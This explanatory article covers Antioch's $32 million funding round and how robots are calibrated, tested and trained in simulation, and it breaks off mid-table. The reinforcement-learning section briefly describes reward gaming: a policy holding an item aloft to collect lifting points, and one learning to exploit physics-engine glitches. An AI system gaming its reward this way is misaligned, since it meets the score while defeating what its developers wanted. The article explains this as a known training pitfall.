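# Antioch's $32 million funding round and the case for training and testing robots in simulation

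## What Antioch announced, and why robots are short of data

Antioch is a New York company that makes simulation software for physical AI, which senses and acts in the physical world through machines such as robots, drones, vehicles and smart cameras. On 8 September 2026 it announced a $32 million Series A, usually a startup's first large round after its seed money. The venture capital firm Greylock led the round, and its partner Saam Motamedi joined Antioch's board. According to The Next Web's *Antioch raises $32m to test robots in simulation before they touch hardware*, the firms A*, Category Ventures, BoxGroup and Icehouse Ventures also invested, as did individuals including Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, and Adrian Macneil, chief executive of the robotics software company Foxglove. Antioch did not disclose a valuation. Axios (2026) had already reported on 25 August,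 from a filing with the US securities regulator, that the company was seeking nearly $32 million.

This was Antioch's third round in nine months. SiliconANGLE's *Antioch lands $4.25M in preseed funding to accelerate autonomous robot testing* (2025) covered the first, in December 2025. A seed round of $8.5 million followed in April 2026, at a valuation that TechCrunch put at $60 million. Reports of the total differ. Antioch's own figure is $40.5 million, while SiliconANGLE's *Antioch raises $32M to move robot testing into simulation* (2026) gives $44.75 million. The gap is exactly the December money, which Antioch left out when it added up its rounds. (An April article, SiliconANGLE's *Antioch prepares to accelerate simulated testing for autonomous robots after raising $8.5M* (2026), puts the first round at $4.5 million, which fits neither total.)

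Harry Mellsop, Alex Langshur, Michael Calvey, Colton Swingle and Collin Schlager founded Antioch in May 2025, according to Robotics and Automation News. Mellsop, Langshur and Calvey had earlier built Transpose, a security and intelligence platform that the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis bought in 2023. The Robot Report's *Antioch raises pre-seed funding to accelerate AI robotics testing* (2025) reports that Mellsop had worked on the vision team of Tesla's Autopilot, Swingle on systems for validating models at Google DeepMind, and Schlager on the research behind a wearable device at Meta. All three had seen a rich company build test tools for its own use. In an article reposted in Hernández Dalas's *Antioch raises funding to bring ‘software speed’ to robot development* (2026), Mellsop says the founders spent six months building their own tools before they took on large customers in November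 2025.

Mellsop pitches simulation as a way to avoid expensive physical testing. He told The Robot Report that some teams rent Airbnbs to test household robots overnight, while others spend millions on fake warehouses and neighbourhoods. He says Tesla, the driverless-car company Waymo and the defence company Anduril spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on simulation to avoid this. Tesla does have a large simulation effort, but it also has a very large fleet of cars on the road, so its success doesn't show how far simulation would have taken it without the fleet.

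### The headline and what Mellsop said

In *Here's A $32 Million Bet That Robots Don't Need A Billion Dollars*, a summary of his Forbes article, the journalist John Koetsier contrasts Antioch with Figure, a maker of humanoid robots. Figure has committed a billion dollars to collecting real-world data, meaning recordings of physical events made by robots or by people. Antioch's alternative is simulated data, which consists of images, sensor readings and movements generated by a simulator.

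By Koetsier's account, Mellsop thinks Figure's approach is out of reach for most companies, not that it is wrong. He calls real-world data the gold standard and says that simulation makes developers "sample efficient". In machine learning, a method is sample efficient if it reaches a given level of skill from few examples. Mellsop uses the term more narrowly to mean needing few real examples, since a developer may still run through millions of simulated ones. The developer does most of the training in simulation, then uses a limited stock of good real data to correct the simulator.

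So nobody at Antioch is proposing to do without real data. (A headline about another startup went further: Dina (2026), in *Machenta’s $40M seed bets robots can learn without real-world data*, reported that round seven weeks later.)

The comparison is also imperfect because Figure is gathering data to train robots, while Antioch mostly sells a way to test them. Antioch's announcement, reproduced in *Antioch*, a company profile on the jobs site Simplify, lists three uses for the product, only one of which is generating training data. The other two are checking every change before it reaches hardware and letting engineers diagnose and fix faults without waiting for the next physical test. Antioch's best-known customer is Amazon's Ring, which makes doorbells and security cameras. These devices don't have to pick anything up, and contact between objects is one of the things Antioch says hand-built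 simulators handle badly, so success with cameras would be weak evidence that the product works for robot hands. The other named customer, Launchpad Build AI, makes manufacturing systems, which is closer to the problem Figure is working on.

Antioch expects simulators learned entirely from data to win in the end. It thinks they are held back today because most teams have too little physical data to build one. Its bet is therefore partly about what robot developers should do while real data remains scarce and expensive.

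### How a robot learns to pack a box

A warehouse might use a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper and an overhead camera to pack goods into cardboard boxes at the end of a line. To automate this, engineers traditionally write and connect separate programs that find the item, choose a grasp, plan a path and recover from a slip. This works well when every item arrives in the same place, but in most warehouses it doesn't. In *I changed my mind about world models*, Lorica (2026) describes jobs in which the robot and its workspace stay much the same while packages turn up in different positions and groceries in different shapes. He writes that such jobs are common and still expensive to automate.

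The alternative is to have the robot learn a policy, a program that turns sensor readings into movements. Many times a second, the policy takes in the latest camera image and the angles of the arm's joints (together, the observation *o*) and outputs the next small movement (the action *a*). In symbols, *a* = π(*o*), where π is usually a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the robot packs the box.

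One way to do this is imitation. A person packs boxes with the arm, often steering it remotely (teleoperation), while a computer records what the camera sees and what the arm does. Each recording, called a demonstration, yields a long series of pairs (*o*, *a*). In the simplest version, training minimizes the average squared difference between π(*o*) and the recorded *a*. A policy can learn a passable version of a task this way fairly quickly. But when the arm drifts a centimetre to one side, the camera shows a scene that appears in no demonstration, the next movement is a little worse, and the errors build on one another. To guard against this, people have to record recoveries from mistakes, as well as items and boxes in many different positions, which takes many hours.

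The other way is trial and error, called reinforcement learning. The developer sets a score, such as 1 if the item ends up in the box and 0 if it does not. After each attempt, training adjusts the policy's numbers to make movements that led to higher scores more likely. No one has to demonstrate anything, and the policy may find a better grasp than a person would have shown it. But it needs many attempts, and nearly all the early ones fail. If each attempt takes thirty seconds, including the time to empty the box again, one arm running day and night would need 347 days to make a million attempts, and it would damage a lot of merchandise.

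Developers can use both methods in turn. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robot learning to follow the path of language models, with a broad first round of imitation on a very large scale, known as pretraining, followed by reinforcement learning in simulation. Simulation would play a large part, but developers would first need to obtain a great many demonstrations.

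### Why nobody has an internet of robot movements

*How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) says the largest language models are now trained on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). It also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that language models' training datasets have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Most of the early data came from the public web. It was poor material, full of menus, cookie notices and error messages, but there was so much of it that this hardly mattered. Vedder gives the example of one well-known collection of web text that shrank from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes once researchers had removed the repetition and junk.

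People wrote those pages for one another, and developers collected them afterwards. But when a warehouse worker packs hundreds of boxes in a shift, nobody records the angle of her wrist or how hard she squeezes. A video of her would show what moves where, but not the forces, and it would show a hand with five fingers, whereas the robot arm has a gripper with two. Robots do log their own joint angles and motor currents, but only where a company has already put them to work, which is what the data is supposed to make possible.

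The recordings that do exist also transfer poorly between machines. SiliconANGLE noted in December 2025 that robots now include humanoids, robot dogs, forklifts, arms and drones, and that software that works on one may not work on another. Antioch points out in its announcement that most physical data shows normal operation, that failures are rare in it, and that data from the newest version of a machine is even rarer. For example, if engineers fit longer fingers to a robot's gripper in March, the recordings from February come from a slightly different robot.

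These arguments come from a vendor whose product relieves the shortage they describe. But Lorica, who writes a newsletter and doesn't sell a simulator, also writes that robots lack the vast stores of experience that language models have. Neither Figure nor Antioch disputes that the shortage exists, but they disagree about what to do about it.

### What a simulator does

A simulator is a program that calculates what would happen. For the box-packing arm, it stores the shapes, positions, speeds, weights and surfaces of the arm, the item, the box and the table. A physics engine calculates the forces on each of them and moves everything forward by one time step, often about a thousandth of a second. A second component, the renderer, draws what the camera would see. The policy receives that picture and the simulated joint angles, returns a movement, and the cycle repeats. Because the policy's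 inputs and outputs are just numbers, the same policy can control either a simulated arm or a real one.

Simulation removes most of what makes trial and error impractical. Nobody has to empty the box or replace a dropped vase. The simulator also holds the exact position of every object at every moment, so its pictures come with perfect labels, which people would otherwise have to add by hand. A thousand simulated arms working at ordinary speed would finish the million attempts in a little over eight hours, compared with 347 days for the single arm. Schlager argues in Robotics and Automation News that no team can stage every situation a machine might meet, whereas a simulator can produce any number of them for testing and repeat each one exactly. The simulated situations may not resemble what happens in a real warehouse, however.

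A simulator's calculation is only as good as the description it is given. Real cardboard flaps bend, and they bend differently on a damp day. A single number for friction does not capture how shrink-wrap slides under a rubber fingertip. Light glares off tape. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and its performance on the real machine. If the arm packs the box in 95 of 100 simulated trials and in 70 of 100 real ones, the gap is 25 percentage points. A developer can narrow it by describing the world more carefully, but this is slow, skilled work. Lorica writes that simulation does reduce physical testing, but that building a simulator that captures the properties on which success depends is itself labour intensive. Some of the money saved by not building a fake warehouse is therefore spent on building the simulated one.

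How much the gap matters depends on whether the developer is training or testing. Training changes the policy, while testing only measures how often it succeeds. If the simulated cardboard is a little too stiff, a policy trained on it will still learn where to reach and how to clear the rim of the box, and a few attempts on the real arm will expose what it got wrong. A test on the same cardboard will give the wrong success rate, and nothing inside the simulation will reveal the mistake. Using one simulator for both jobs is riskier still. If the policy has learned to brace an item against a flap that would buckle in reality, that habit will help it pass the simulated test and then make it fail in the warehouse.

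### The bet, taken apart

With these distinctions in hand, the bet that Koetsier described comes apart into three claims. They can be true or false separately.

The claim closest to his headline is that simulation can supply most of a robot's training experience. If experience is measured by the number of attempts, this is almost too easy to achieve, because simulated attempts cost so little that any developer who uses them will soon have more of them than real ones. A more demanding test is how well a robot performs after such training, and how many real demonstrations it still needed. Vedder forecasts imitation on a huge scale first and simulation second, which suggests that robots may still need a lot of real demonstrations.

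Antioch's business depends on the claim that simulation can replace most physical tests. Reports in April put the claim more strongly. SiliconANGLE described the company's mission as replacing the need for testing in the physical world, and Robotics and Automation News wrote that the platform would eliminate it. In the September announcement, Antioch accepts that test sites, hardware rigs and fleets are necessary but objects that they are slow, expensive and limited in what they cover, while Ring's product chief, Jason Mitura, speaks of relying less on physical test programmes. "Most" is therefore a fair reading of Antioch's current position. Replacing even most tests would be difficult, because the failures that a company most needs to catch may be the ones its simulator gets wrong.

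The other two claims depend on the last one, that a modest amount of real data can keep the simulator accurate. University of Minnesota's *Learning from Reality Without Giving Up the Model* offers respectable support for a version of this claim. It argues that a model of a physical system can be useful even when its numerical predictions are wrong, because it may still indicate which direction to improve in, while runs on the real system supply the actual results. That is a good reason to train with an imperfect simulator, but a weaker reason to test with one, because a testing customer is paying for the numerical prediction. Antioch's announcement also doesn't put a figure on "modest". The amount presumably varies a great deal between a doorbell camera and an arm that has to fold down a cardboard flap, and it depends on which parts of the machine an engineer can model from the specifications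 and which she has to measure.

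## How a simulated copy of a machine is built and fitted to reality

The manufacturer's drawings for a robot arm give the length of each link and the angle at which each joint stops, but not the friction in the elbow after a year of work or the weight of the air hose that a technician has since taped along the forearm. Antioch therefore programs what it can know in advance, such as geometry and sensor layout, and uses real data to learn the rest, according to The Next Web. In the job described by Antioch's January advertisement, *Simulation Engineer* (2026), the engineer turns incomplete specifications and messy recordings into a working model, and writes down her assumptions and whatever she could not find out. She is done when the model matches reality within tolerances set for that customer and that use.

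### From drawings to a moving machine

The copy starts as a file in OpenUSD, a format for describing three-dimensional objects. Antioch's software loads the robot from this file as a set of rigid links connected by joints. Each link has a mass, a centre of mass and usually two shapes, a detailed one for the simulated camera and a coarse one for collisions, because collision checks on a detailed surface are slow. Physics engines work fastest with convex shapes, which have no hollows. But if an open carton's collision shape is a single convex one, the carton becomes a solid block that nothing can enter, so the engineer has to build it from five panels and attach the flaps on separate hinges.

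Then the joints need motors. A common type of controller pulls each joint towards its target angle like a spring, while a damper resists the movement. The turning force is

τ = *k*ₚ(*q*\* − *q*) − *k*ᵈ*q̇*

where *q* is the joint's angle, *q*\* the target, *q̇* the speed at which the joint turns, and *k*ₚ and *k*ᵈ two numbers called gains. A high *k*ₚ makes the arm stiff and quick, and a low one makes it lag behind its target. Manufacturers don't always publish the gains, so engineers often have to estimate them.

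The physics engine moves the simulation forward in small steps. Nebius' *Accelerating physical AI development*, a promotional account by a cloud company that supplies Antioch's computers, puts the rate at 240 steps a second for scenes that engineers watch live in a browser. Runs without video go faster than real time. Each step covers 4.2 milliseconds of simulated time at that rate, so a gripper moving at 1 m/s travels 4.2 mm per step, about the thickness of a corrugated cardboard flap. The fingertip may be just short of the flap in one step and inside it in the next. The engine then pushes the two apart with a force that depends on its own settings as much as on the cardboard. Shorter steps reduce the problem, but the simulation takes longer to calculate.

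Nebius also lists software that Antioch ran while trying out the Nebius service, including classical physics solvers, differentiable solvers and world models. Classical solvers calculate motion from programmed laws, and differentiable solvers also calculate how that motion would change if a setting changed. World models are neural networks that learn from data to predict or generate scenes. Nebius doesn't explain what each one does in a customer's simulation.

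An engineer can start building the surroundings from ready-made parts, though libraries of these parts will rarely include the customer's own cartons and shelving. NVIDIA's *A Beginner's Guide to Simulating and Testing Robots with ROS 2* mentions more than a thousand objects with physical properties already filled in, and models of real sensors from makers such as Intel, Orbbec and HESAI. In the April article that Hernández Dalas reposted, Mellsop also named the game engine Unreal and the generative models of the startup World Labs as tools that make realistic scenes easier to produce.

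### Cameras, radar and the robot's own software

A clean computer-generated picture does not closely match what a camera delivers. NVIDIA's *What Is Sensor Simulation?* lists effects a simulator has to reproduce, including lens distortion, motion blur, noise in low light and, for radar, signals that bounce off several surfaces before returning. In its advertisement, Antioch also asks for models of the next stage, which is the chip that processes the raw image before any other software receives it, and of the equivalent processing in a radar. This stage matters because a camera's chip typically smooths away noise and may remove a faint object with it.

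Engineers can measure part of this directly. In a typical camera sensor, the variance of a pixel's value rises in a straight line with its brightness. So an engineer can photograph an evenly lit grey surface at several brightness levels, plot variance against brightness, and read the noise model off the slope and intercept. The advertisement mentions EMVA 1288, a standard for such measurements. The effects of rain on the lens or headlights at night are harder to measure because no single straight line describes them.

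Speed settings can also remove important visual details. Antioch's developer guide lists three levels of picture quality, the fastest of which turns off reflections and translucency. According to the guide, these settings can affect the simulated sensors as well as the picture on the engineer's screen. A team using the fastest level might therefore test its box-packing arm without the glare that packing tape produces in a real warehouse.

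Finally, the customer's own control program has to run with the simulator. In the guide's example project, the simulator runs in one software container and the release version of the robot's program runs in another. The two can exchange sensor readings and commands through ROS 2, a widely used messaging system for robots, for which NVIDIA's simulator has a connector. This arrangement, which NVIDIA's *Robotics Simulation* calls software-in-the-loop, has the advantage of testing the customer's actual code, including any bugs.

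Timing is the simulation's weak point. Antioch runs the control program and the simulator on the same cloud machine, while a real arm may carry a much slower computer. If the real program takes 50 milliseconds longer to respond, an arm moving at half a metre per second travels another 2.5 cm before it corrects itself, so an engineer has to measure the delay and add it to the simulation. An earlier version of Antioch's software ran control code on a fixed, deterministic schedule, but Antioch cautions in its current guide that a rerun with the same inputs may still differ in outcome or timing. This qualifies Schlager's argument that a simulator can repeat a situation exactly, and it makes a single simulated pass or failure near the limit of a robot's ability weak evidence.

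### What Antioch makes and what it borrows

Much of the software comes from NVIDIA. Isaac Sim is its robot simulator, Omniverse is the surrounding set of libraries for three-dimensional scenes, and Isaac Lab is a framework, built on Isaac Sim, for training policies. NVIDIA's *What Is Isaac Sim?* describes a sequence much like the one above: import the robot and the scene, configure materials and sensors, simulate, then connect outside software. In September, SiliconANGLE reported that Antioch was still integrating these tools. The developer guide now lists ready-made versions of Isaac Sim 6.0.1 and Isaac Lab 3.0, along with a basic version for customers who bring their own simulator.

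| Part of the simulation | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Physics engine and renderer | NVIDIA (Isaac Sim), unless the customer brings another simulator |
| Framework for training policies | NVIDIA (Isaac Lab) |
| Objects and surroundings | NVIDIA's library, other companies' scene generators, Antioch's own 3D artists |
| Models of particular sensors and motors | Antioch, NVIDIA and some sensor makers |
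| Calibration to the customer's machine | Antioch |
| Software for running and recording tests | Antioch |
| Computers | Nebius and Google's cloud |
| Control program | The customer |

In April, Mellsop compared Antioch to Cursor, a tool that gives programmers access to other companies' AI models, as SiliconANGLE reported. The comparison fits because Antioch builds on Isaac Sim, which anyone can use, including its competitors and larger customers. If Antioch's simulations are more accurate than theirs, the reason is likely its sensor models and calibration.

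### Calibration as a search for the best settings

Calibration, which engineers also call system identification, means adjusting a simulator's settings until its output matches measurements of the real system. One standard way of writing it down appears in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026). Let θ be the list of unknown settings, *s*ₜ the recorded state of the robot at step *t*, *a*ₜ the action it took, and *f* one step of the simulator. Calibration looks for the θ that minimises

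Σₜ ‖*f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ; θ) − *s*ₜ₊₁‖²

The program puts the simulated robot into a recorded state, applies the recorded action, and measures how far the resulting state is from the real robot's next recorded state. It squares these differences, adds them up over the whole recording, and chooses the settings with the smallest total.

A sliding block shows the idea with a single unknown, the friction coefficient μ. An engineer releases a block on a table at 1 m/s and it slides 0.17 m before it stops. Friction slows it at a rate of μ*g*, where *g* is gravity (9.81 m/s²), so the distance is *d* = *v*²/(2μ*g*). Solving for μ gives 1/(2 × 9.81 × 0.17), or about 0.30. A search program without the formula would find the same answer by trying different values in the simulation. With μ at 0.2, the simulated block slides 0.255 m, which is too far. With 0.4, it stops too soon, after 0.127 m. With 0.3, it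 slides 0.170 m, which closely matches the real block. The engineer has to measure the speed accurately because it is squared in the formula, so a 5% error in speed makes the friction coefficient wrong by about 10%.

The time step also affects the result. A common method updates the block's speed at each step, then moves the block at the new speed. At 240 steps a second, this makes the simulated block stop about 2 mm short of the position given by the formula, and at 100 steps a second about 5 mm short. To match the recording, the search returns a friction value of 0.296 or 0.291 instead of 0.300. That is harmless here, but the fitted value now includes a small correction for the solver, so it will be slightly off for anyone who changes the time step or uses it in another simulator. The same problem occurs with robots. In *Tune to Learn* (2026), a study of how controller gains affect robot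 learning, the real arm's control loop ran 1,000 times a second, while the simulated physics ran only 100 times a second. The researchers name this as one cause of the discrepancy that their calibration had to reduce.

A robot arm has many more unknowns. *REALM* (2025), a simulated benchmark for robot arms, fits 14 of them, covering joint friction and armature, the extra inertia of the spinning motors. It also measures error more strictly, by replaying a whole movement without resetting to the recorded state at every step and comparing the joint angles throughout. Small errors therefore build up as they would in use.

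No formula gives the 14 unknowns directly, so researchers usually treat the simulator as a black box and try many settings. *Tune to Learn* uses an algorithm called CMA-ES, which draws a batch of candidate settings at random, shifts and reshapes the distribution around those with the smallest errors, and draws again. Testing candidates one at a time is slow, as *REALM* found with a simulator that could not readily run different versions of the arm in parallel. *SimVLA* (2026), which trains robots to follow written instructions, runs 4,096 simulations at once in Isaac Lab, which cuts the search from hours to minutes.

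For a candidate to be accepted, *SimVLA* also requires the gripper's position, the gripper's rotation and the joint angles each to stay within a set limit at every moment of the recording. Checking the gripper as well as the joints is useful because a sum over joint angles gives every joint's error the same weight, even though some errors move the gripper much further than others. An error of 0.01 radians in the shoulder moves the end of an 80 cm arm by 8 mm, while the same error in the wrist moves the fingertips by perhaps 1 mm. Checking every moment is useful because an arm can follow its path closely on average and still be a centimetre out when the fingers close.

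### When a good fit predicts badly

Suppose the engineer pushes a block along the table with a steady force of 10 newtons and records an acceleration of 2 m/s². She knows neither its mass *m* nor its friction coefficient μ, so she has one equation, *a* = *F*/*m* − μ*g*, with two unknowns. A 2 kg block with a friction coefficient of 0.31 fits, as does a 4 kg block with a coefficient of 0.05, and for each mass in between there is a coefficient that fits too. The simulated motion matches the recording in every case, so a longer recording of the same push wouldn't show which values are right.

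The two blocks behave differently in other situations. Under a push of 20 newtons, the light one accelerates at 7 m/s² and the heavy one at 4.5 m/s². If released at 1 m/s, the light one slides 17 cm and the heavy one 1 metre. A gripper also needs twice the force to lift the heavy one. If the engineer picked the wrong mass and friction values, her simulator would have a fitting error of zero but still be useless for predicting whether the item stops before the edge of the table.

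She can fix this easily with a different recording. The earlier sliding test gives the friction without the mass, because the mass cancels out, and the push then gives the mass. Another push at 20 newtons would also work. A second push at 10 newtons would not, even as a check held out of the calibration, because both blocks would pass. So a held-out scenario is informative only if it differs from the calibration data in a way that would expose a wrong setting, and this includes the scenarios that Ring held out.

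In a robot's joints, friction and the gain *k*ₚ are easily confused in this way. When a joint moves slowly, it lags behind its target by roughly the friction divided by *k*ₚ. Friction of 2 newton-metres with a gain of 100 gives a lag of 0.02 radians, and so does friction of 4 newton-metres with a gain of 200. But if the arm picks up an object that adds a load of 10 newton-metres, the joint sags by another 0.1 radians with the lower gain and by only 0.05 with the higher one. The end of a half-metre arm would drop by 5 cm in the first case and 2.5 cm in the second.

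Research groups handle this differently. *REALM* copies the real robot's controller into the simulator and fits only friction and armature. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), which turns recordings of real robots into simulated test scenes, fits only the gains, so the fitted gains will compensate for any friction missing from the simulated joints. *X2Real* (2026), another benchmark, also fits only the controller's settings, then checks the result on a movement not used in the fit. It suggests adding friction and similar quantities in stages, and warns against fitting quantities together when the data cannot separate their effects. Fitting in stages helps only if each stage has a recording that isolates the quantity being fitted; otherwise, the error from one stage carries into the next.

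### Simulators that calculate their own gradients

A black-box search shows only whether one guess was better than another. A differentiable simulator also gives the slope, meaning how much the result would change for a small change in each setting. For the sliding block, the slope is −*d*/μ. At a first guess of 0.2, the block slides 8.5 cm too far and the slope is −1.27 metres per unit of friction, so the program should raise μ by 0.085/1.27, or 0.067. The next guesses are 0.267, 0.296 and 0.300, so three corrections are enough. This saves little with one unknown, but a single backward pass through the calculation can give the slopes for hundreds of settings at once, whereas a black-box search needs more trials as the number of settings grows.

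*Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) tested this approach on a motor with a high gear ratio. It used MJX, a differentiable version of the physics engine MuJoCo, and relied on recorded motion alone, with no sensor for the motor's turning force. The average error in the joint's angle fell from 14.20 milliradians with a baseline model to between 7.54 and 8.73. At the end of a half-metre arm, the error would fall from about 7 mm to about 4 mm.

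They then trained a walking policy for a real robot called miniPi. With the simulator's default motor settings, the robot walked 1.12 m on average and turned 109 degrees off course. With the fitted motor model, it walked 1.64 m and turned 27 degrees off course. This is good evidence that a better motor model can improve a real robot, at least for this machine. The walking test compared the fitted model only with the default settings, so it doesn't show that gradients are better than black-box search.

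Gradients are least reliable at the moment of contact. If simulated fingers miss an item by a millimetre, changing the item's friction has no effect and the gradient is zero. If they touch it, a tiny change may determine whether it slips. The program can therefore get no guidance, or misleading guidance, where a warehouse operator most wants accuracy. Switching to another differentiable physics engine, such as NVIDIA's Newton, doesn't remove this difficulty, which comes from the physics of contact.

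### Rebuilding a scene from photographs

Measuring a whole workspace by hand takes a long time, so developers increasingly reconstruct it from images. The basic method compares two photographs taken from different positions. An object's distance is *Z* = *fB*/δ, where *B* is the distance between the two camera positions, *f* is the focal length in pixels, and δ is how far the object shifts between the pictures, also in pixels. With cameras 10 cm apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object one metre away shifts by 100 pixels. An error of one pixel in that shift changes the calculated distance by about 1 cm. At two metres, the same error changes it by about 4 cm. Using many photographs reduces the error, but shiny film and plain white cardboard have few points to match.

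Newer methods start with a rough three-dimensional scene, draw it from the real camera's position, compare the drawing with the photograph pixel by pixel, and adjust the scene to reduce the difference. The result can look very convincing, but this process fits only the scene's appearance. The back of an object may be a guess, and a full carton looks the same as an empty one despite weighing more. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), which presents simulations reconstructed from real tasks, also lists shape, weight and friction as uncertain.

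The robot's movements must be fitted separately. *RobotArena ∞* replays recorded commands on a simulated arm and tunes the gains until the gripper follows its recorded path. The simulated path was far from the real one before tuning and close to it afterwards. However, the published comparison shows the paths only from above, so it would not show errors in height, which matter a great deal for an arm that lowers goods into a box.

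### Errors that remain after calibration

Most of these fits concern an arm moving through the air. *RobotArena ∞* leaves out the gripper because its recordings show only whether the gripper was open or closed. *X2Real* names task-specific movements and force sensors as promising next steps for calibrating robots that handle objects. A small fitting error is therefore good evidence of where the hand will be, but much weaker evidence of what will happen when it touches something.

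Contact is hard to simulate. The usual model limits the sideways force to μ, the friction coefficient, times the pressing force, with one μ for each pair of materials. But a real rubber fingertip flattens as it presses, grips differently when dusty, and may alternately stick and slip. A small error in position can also make a trial fail, because fingers that arrive a millimetre too far to the left may knock the item over instead of grasping it.

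Soft objects have many more unknowns than rigid ones. A rigid arm has six or seven joint angles, but a metre of cable, divided into one-centimetre pieces for the simulator, has a hundred pieces that can each bend in two directions. Cloth has even more unknowns. Cardboard's stiffness also depends on how it has been handled, since a flap that someone has already folded bends more easily along the crease, and a photograph taken beforehand does not show how easily.

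Machines also change over time. Gears wear and develop play, belts stretch, and a forklift knocks a camera mount two degrees to one side. A calibration describes one machine at the time its data was recorded. Mellsop says Antioch shares physics engines and world models across its customers, so real data from all of them keeps the baseline model calibrated. This should help with things customers have in common, such as a popular camera or the friction of rubber on cardboard, but not with the wear in a particular robot's elbow joint.

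### How much real data calibration needs

Fitting a simulated arm to a real one can take very little real data. In *Tune to Learn*, the real arm swung its joints back and forth by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) for four seconds at each combination of gains, and the researchers used these recordings to fit the friction of every motor. Even fifty such recordings would total less than four minutes, in which a person teleoperating a robot would record only a few demonstrations of packing a box. Antioch's case for correcting a simulator with a modest amount of real data looks strong on this narrow point.

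But the amount of measurement grows with the variety of things the robot touches. Suppose a warehouse uses 20 kinds of packaging and an engineer measures the friction of each with ten slides, at a minute per slide. That takes more than three hours for one surface at one level of humidity. She still has to weigh the items, measure the stiffness of the flaps, photograph the workspace, characterise the camera, and set aside further recordings to check the result. Unlike demonstrations, most of these measurements need an engineer who understands the model. Antioch hopes to hand some of the labour to software, and a later version of its advertisement asks for engineers who can help AI agents create digital copies automatically. An agent can run the search and write the file, but someone still has to take the physical measurements.

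## Training a robot entirely in simulation

Once a simulated arm moves like the real one, an engineer can use it to train a policy. All of the policy's training examples come from the simulator, although the simulator itself is usually built using real measurements. The engineer can train by trial and error or by imitation, as on a real robot, but both methods work differently in simulation because attempts cost almost nothing and the position of every object is available.

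### Thousands of arms at once

For reinforcement learning, the engineer loads several thousand copies of the arm into the simulator, each with its own item and box. All the copies run the same policy. For each observation, the policy outputs a movement with some random variation, so the copies move slightly differently. After a few simulated seconds, the training program adds up each copy's reward and compares it with the average. It adjusts the policy's numbers to make the movements from above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely, then puts the items back and starts again.

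If *w* stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, each adjustment follows the average of

*A* · ∇ log π(*a* | *o*; *w*)

over all the attempts. The second factor is the direction in which to change *w* so that action *a* becomes more likely after observation *o*. The first, *A*, is how much better than average the attempt went, and it is negative for a bad one.

Suppose the policy grasps from above half the time, with 30% success, and from the side half the time, with 10% success. The average is 20%, so a success counts as +0.8 and a failure as −0.2. In 4,000 simulated attempts, about 600 of the 2,000 grasps from above succeed, as do about 200 of the 2,000 from the side. Grasps from above score +0.1 on average and grasps from the side −0.1, so training shifts the policy towards grasping from above. If a single real arm made ten attempts, five of each kind, there would be about a one in three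 chance that the better grasp succeeded no more often than the other.

At the start, however, no copy gets its item into the box. If only a packed item earns a reward, every attempt scores zero and the policy has nothing to learn from. Engineers get round this by giving partial rewards, such as for lifting the item, or by starting some copies with the item already held above the box. Partial rewards can backfire, since a policy that earns points for lifting may hold the item in the air indefinitely. Training also rewards behaviour that works only because of errors in the simulator. If a fingertip ends a time step inside a cardboard flap and the physics engine throws the two apart, an item may fly into the box, and the policy will learn to repeat the movement that caused it.

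Rendering camera images for thousands of simulated copies is slow. A common shortcut is to train one policy on the exact positions stored in the simulator, then train a second policy to imitate it using camera images. Only the second policy has to run on the real robot.

### Demonstrations without a demonstrator

If an ordinary program can use exact positions to work out how to do the task, the first policy is unnecessary. *MolmoB0T* (2026), a study from the Seattle-based Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), used such a program to generate 1.7 million demonstrations. The scenes came from MolmoSpaces, a free collection. It contains more than 230,000 indoor scenes, 130,000 object models and 42 million ready-made grasps, according to Ai2's *MolmoSpaces, an open ecosystem for embodied AI* (2026).

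To put a mug in a bowl, the program first loads the stored grasps for that mug. It ranks them by measures such as their distance from the gripper and from the mug's centre of mass, discards any in which the gripper would hit something, and checks which of the rest the arm can reach. It uses the highest-ranked grasp that remains. The arm then moves to a point just short of the mug, closes the gripper around it, lifts it, carries it over the bowl, lowers it, lets go and returns to its starting position. The simulator records the views from five simulated cameras. The policy trains on images from two of those cameras, along with the joint angles and a written instruction, but never receives the exact positions that the program used.

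The program also produces recoveries from mistakes, which people have to record by hand on a real robot. It adds random errors of up to 2 cm to the arm's movements, so the recordings include many slightly wrong positions and the corrections that follow. If the mug slips out, the program starts the task again, and it discards the recording after more than three retries. During training, the researchers gave the retries three times the usual weight.

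The result was 5,704 hours of simulated robot experience, which a hundred data-centre graphics processors could generate in about 65 hours. The program succeeded in about 80% of attempts at picking things up with a fixed arm but only about 25% of attempts at opening drawers and cabinets with a mobile robot. The dataset contains only the successes, so it lacks situations that were too hard for the program. For some tasks, such as tucking in a crumpled flap, nobody may be able to write such a program. Reinforcement learning doesn't need one, and *MolmoSpaces* (2026), the paper on the collection, describes plans to support it at scale.

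### Training for a range of worlds

A policy trained in a single simulated world may come to depend on that world's exact friction or lighting. Domain randomisation counters this by varying the simulator's physics and appearance during training. Let θ again be the simulator's settings, *p* the distribution from which the program draws them, and *J*(π, θ) the average score of policy π under settings θ. Training looks for the policy that maximises

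E[*J*(π, θ)], with θ drawn from *p*

which is the policy's score averaged over all the simulated worlds. If only the friction μ varies, and every value from 0.2 to 0.6 is equally likely, the average is

(1/0.4) ∫ *J*(π, μ) dμ, from μ = 0.2 to μ = 0.6

Suppose the arm carries goods to the box on a flat tray, one metre in a straight line, speeding up for the first half and slowing down for the second. The goods slip if the acceleration *a* exceeds μ*g*. The trip takes 2/√*a* seconds. The policy earns 1 point if the goods stay on and loses 0.05 points for every second of the trip. It can't measure how slippery the tray is, so it uses the same acceleration every time.

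At an acceleration of 1.96 m/s², the limit for a friction coefficient of 0.2, the goods always stay on, the trip takes 1.43 seconds, and the average score is 0.93. At 2.94 m/s², the limit for a coefficient of 0.3, the trip is about a quarter of a second shorter, but the goods slip on a quarter of the trays and the score falls to 0.69. So training settles on 1.96 m/s². The table shows how the result for a real tray with a coefficient of 0.3 depends on the range of friction used in training.

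| Friction range in training | Acceleration learned | Time per trip | On the real tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 4.41 m/s² | 0.95 s | The goods slip every time |
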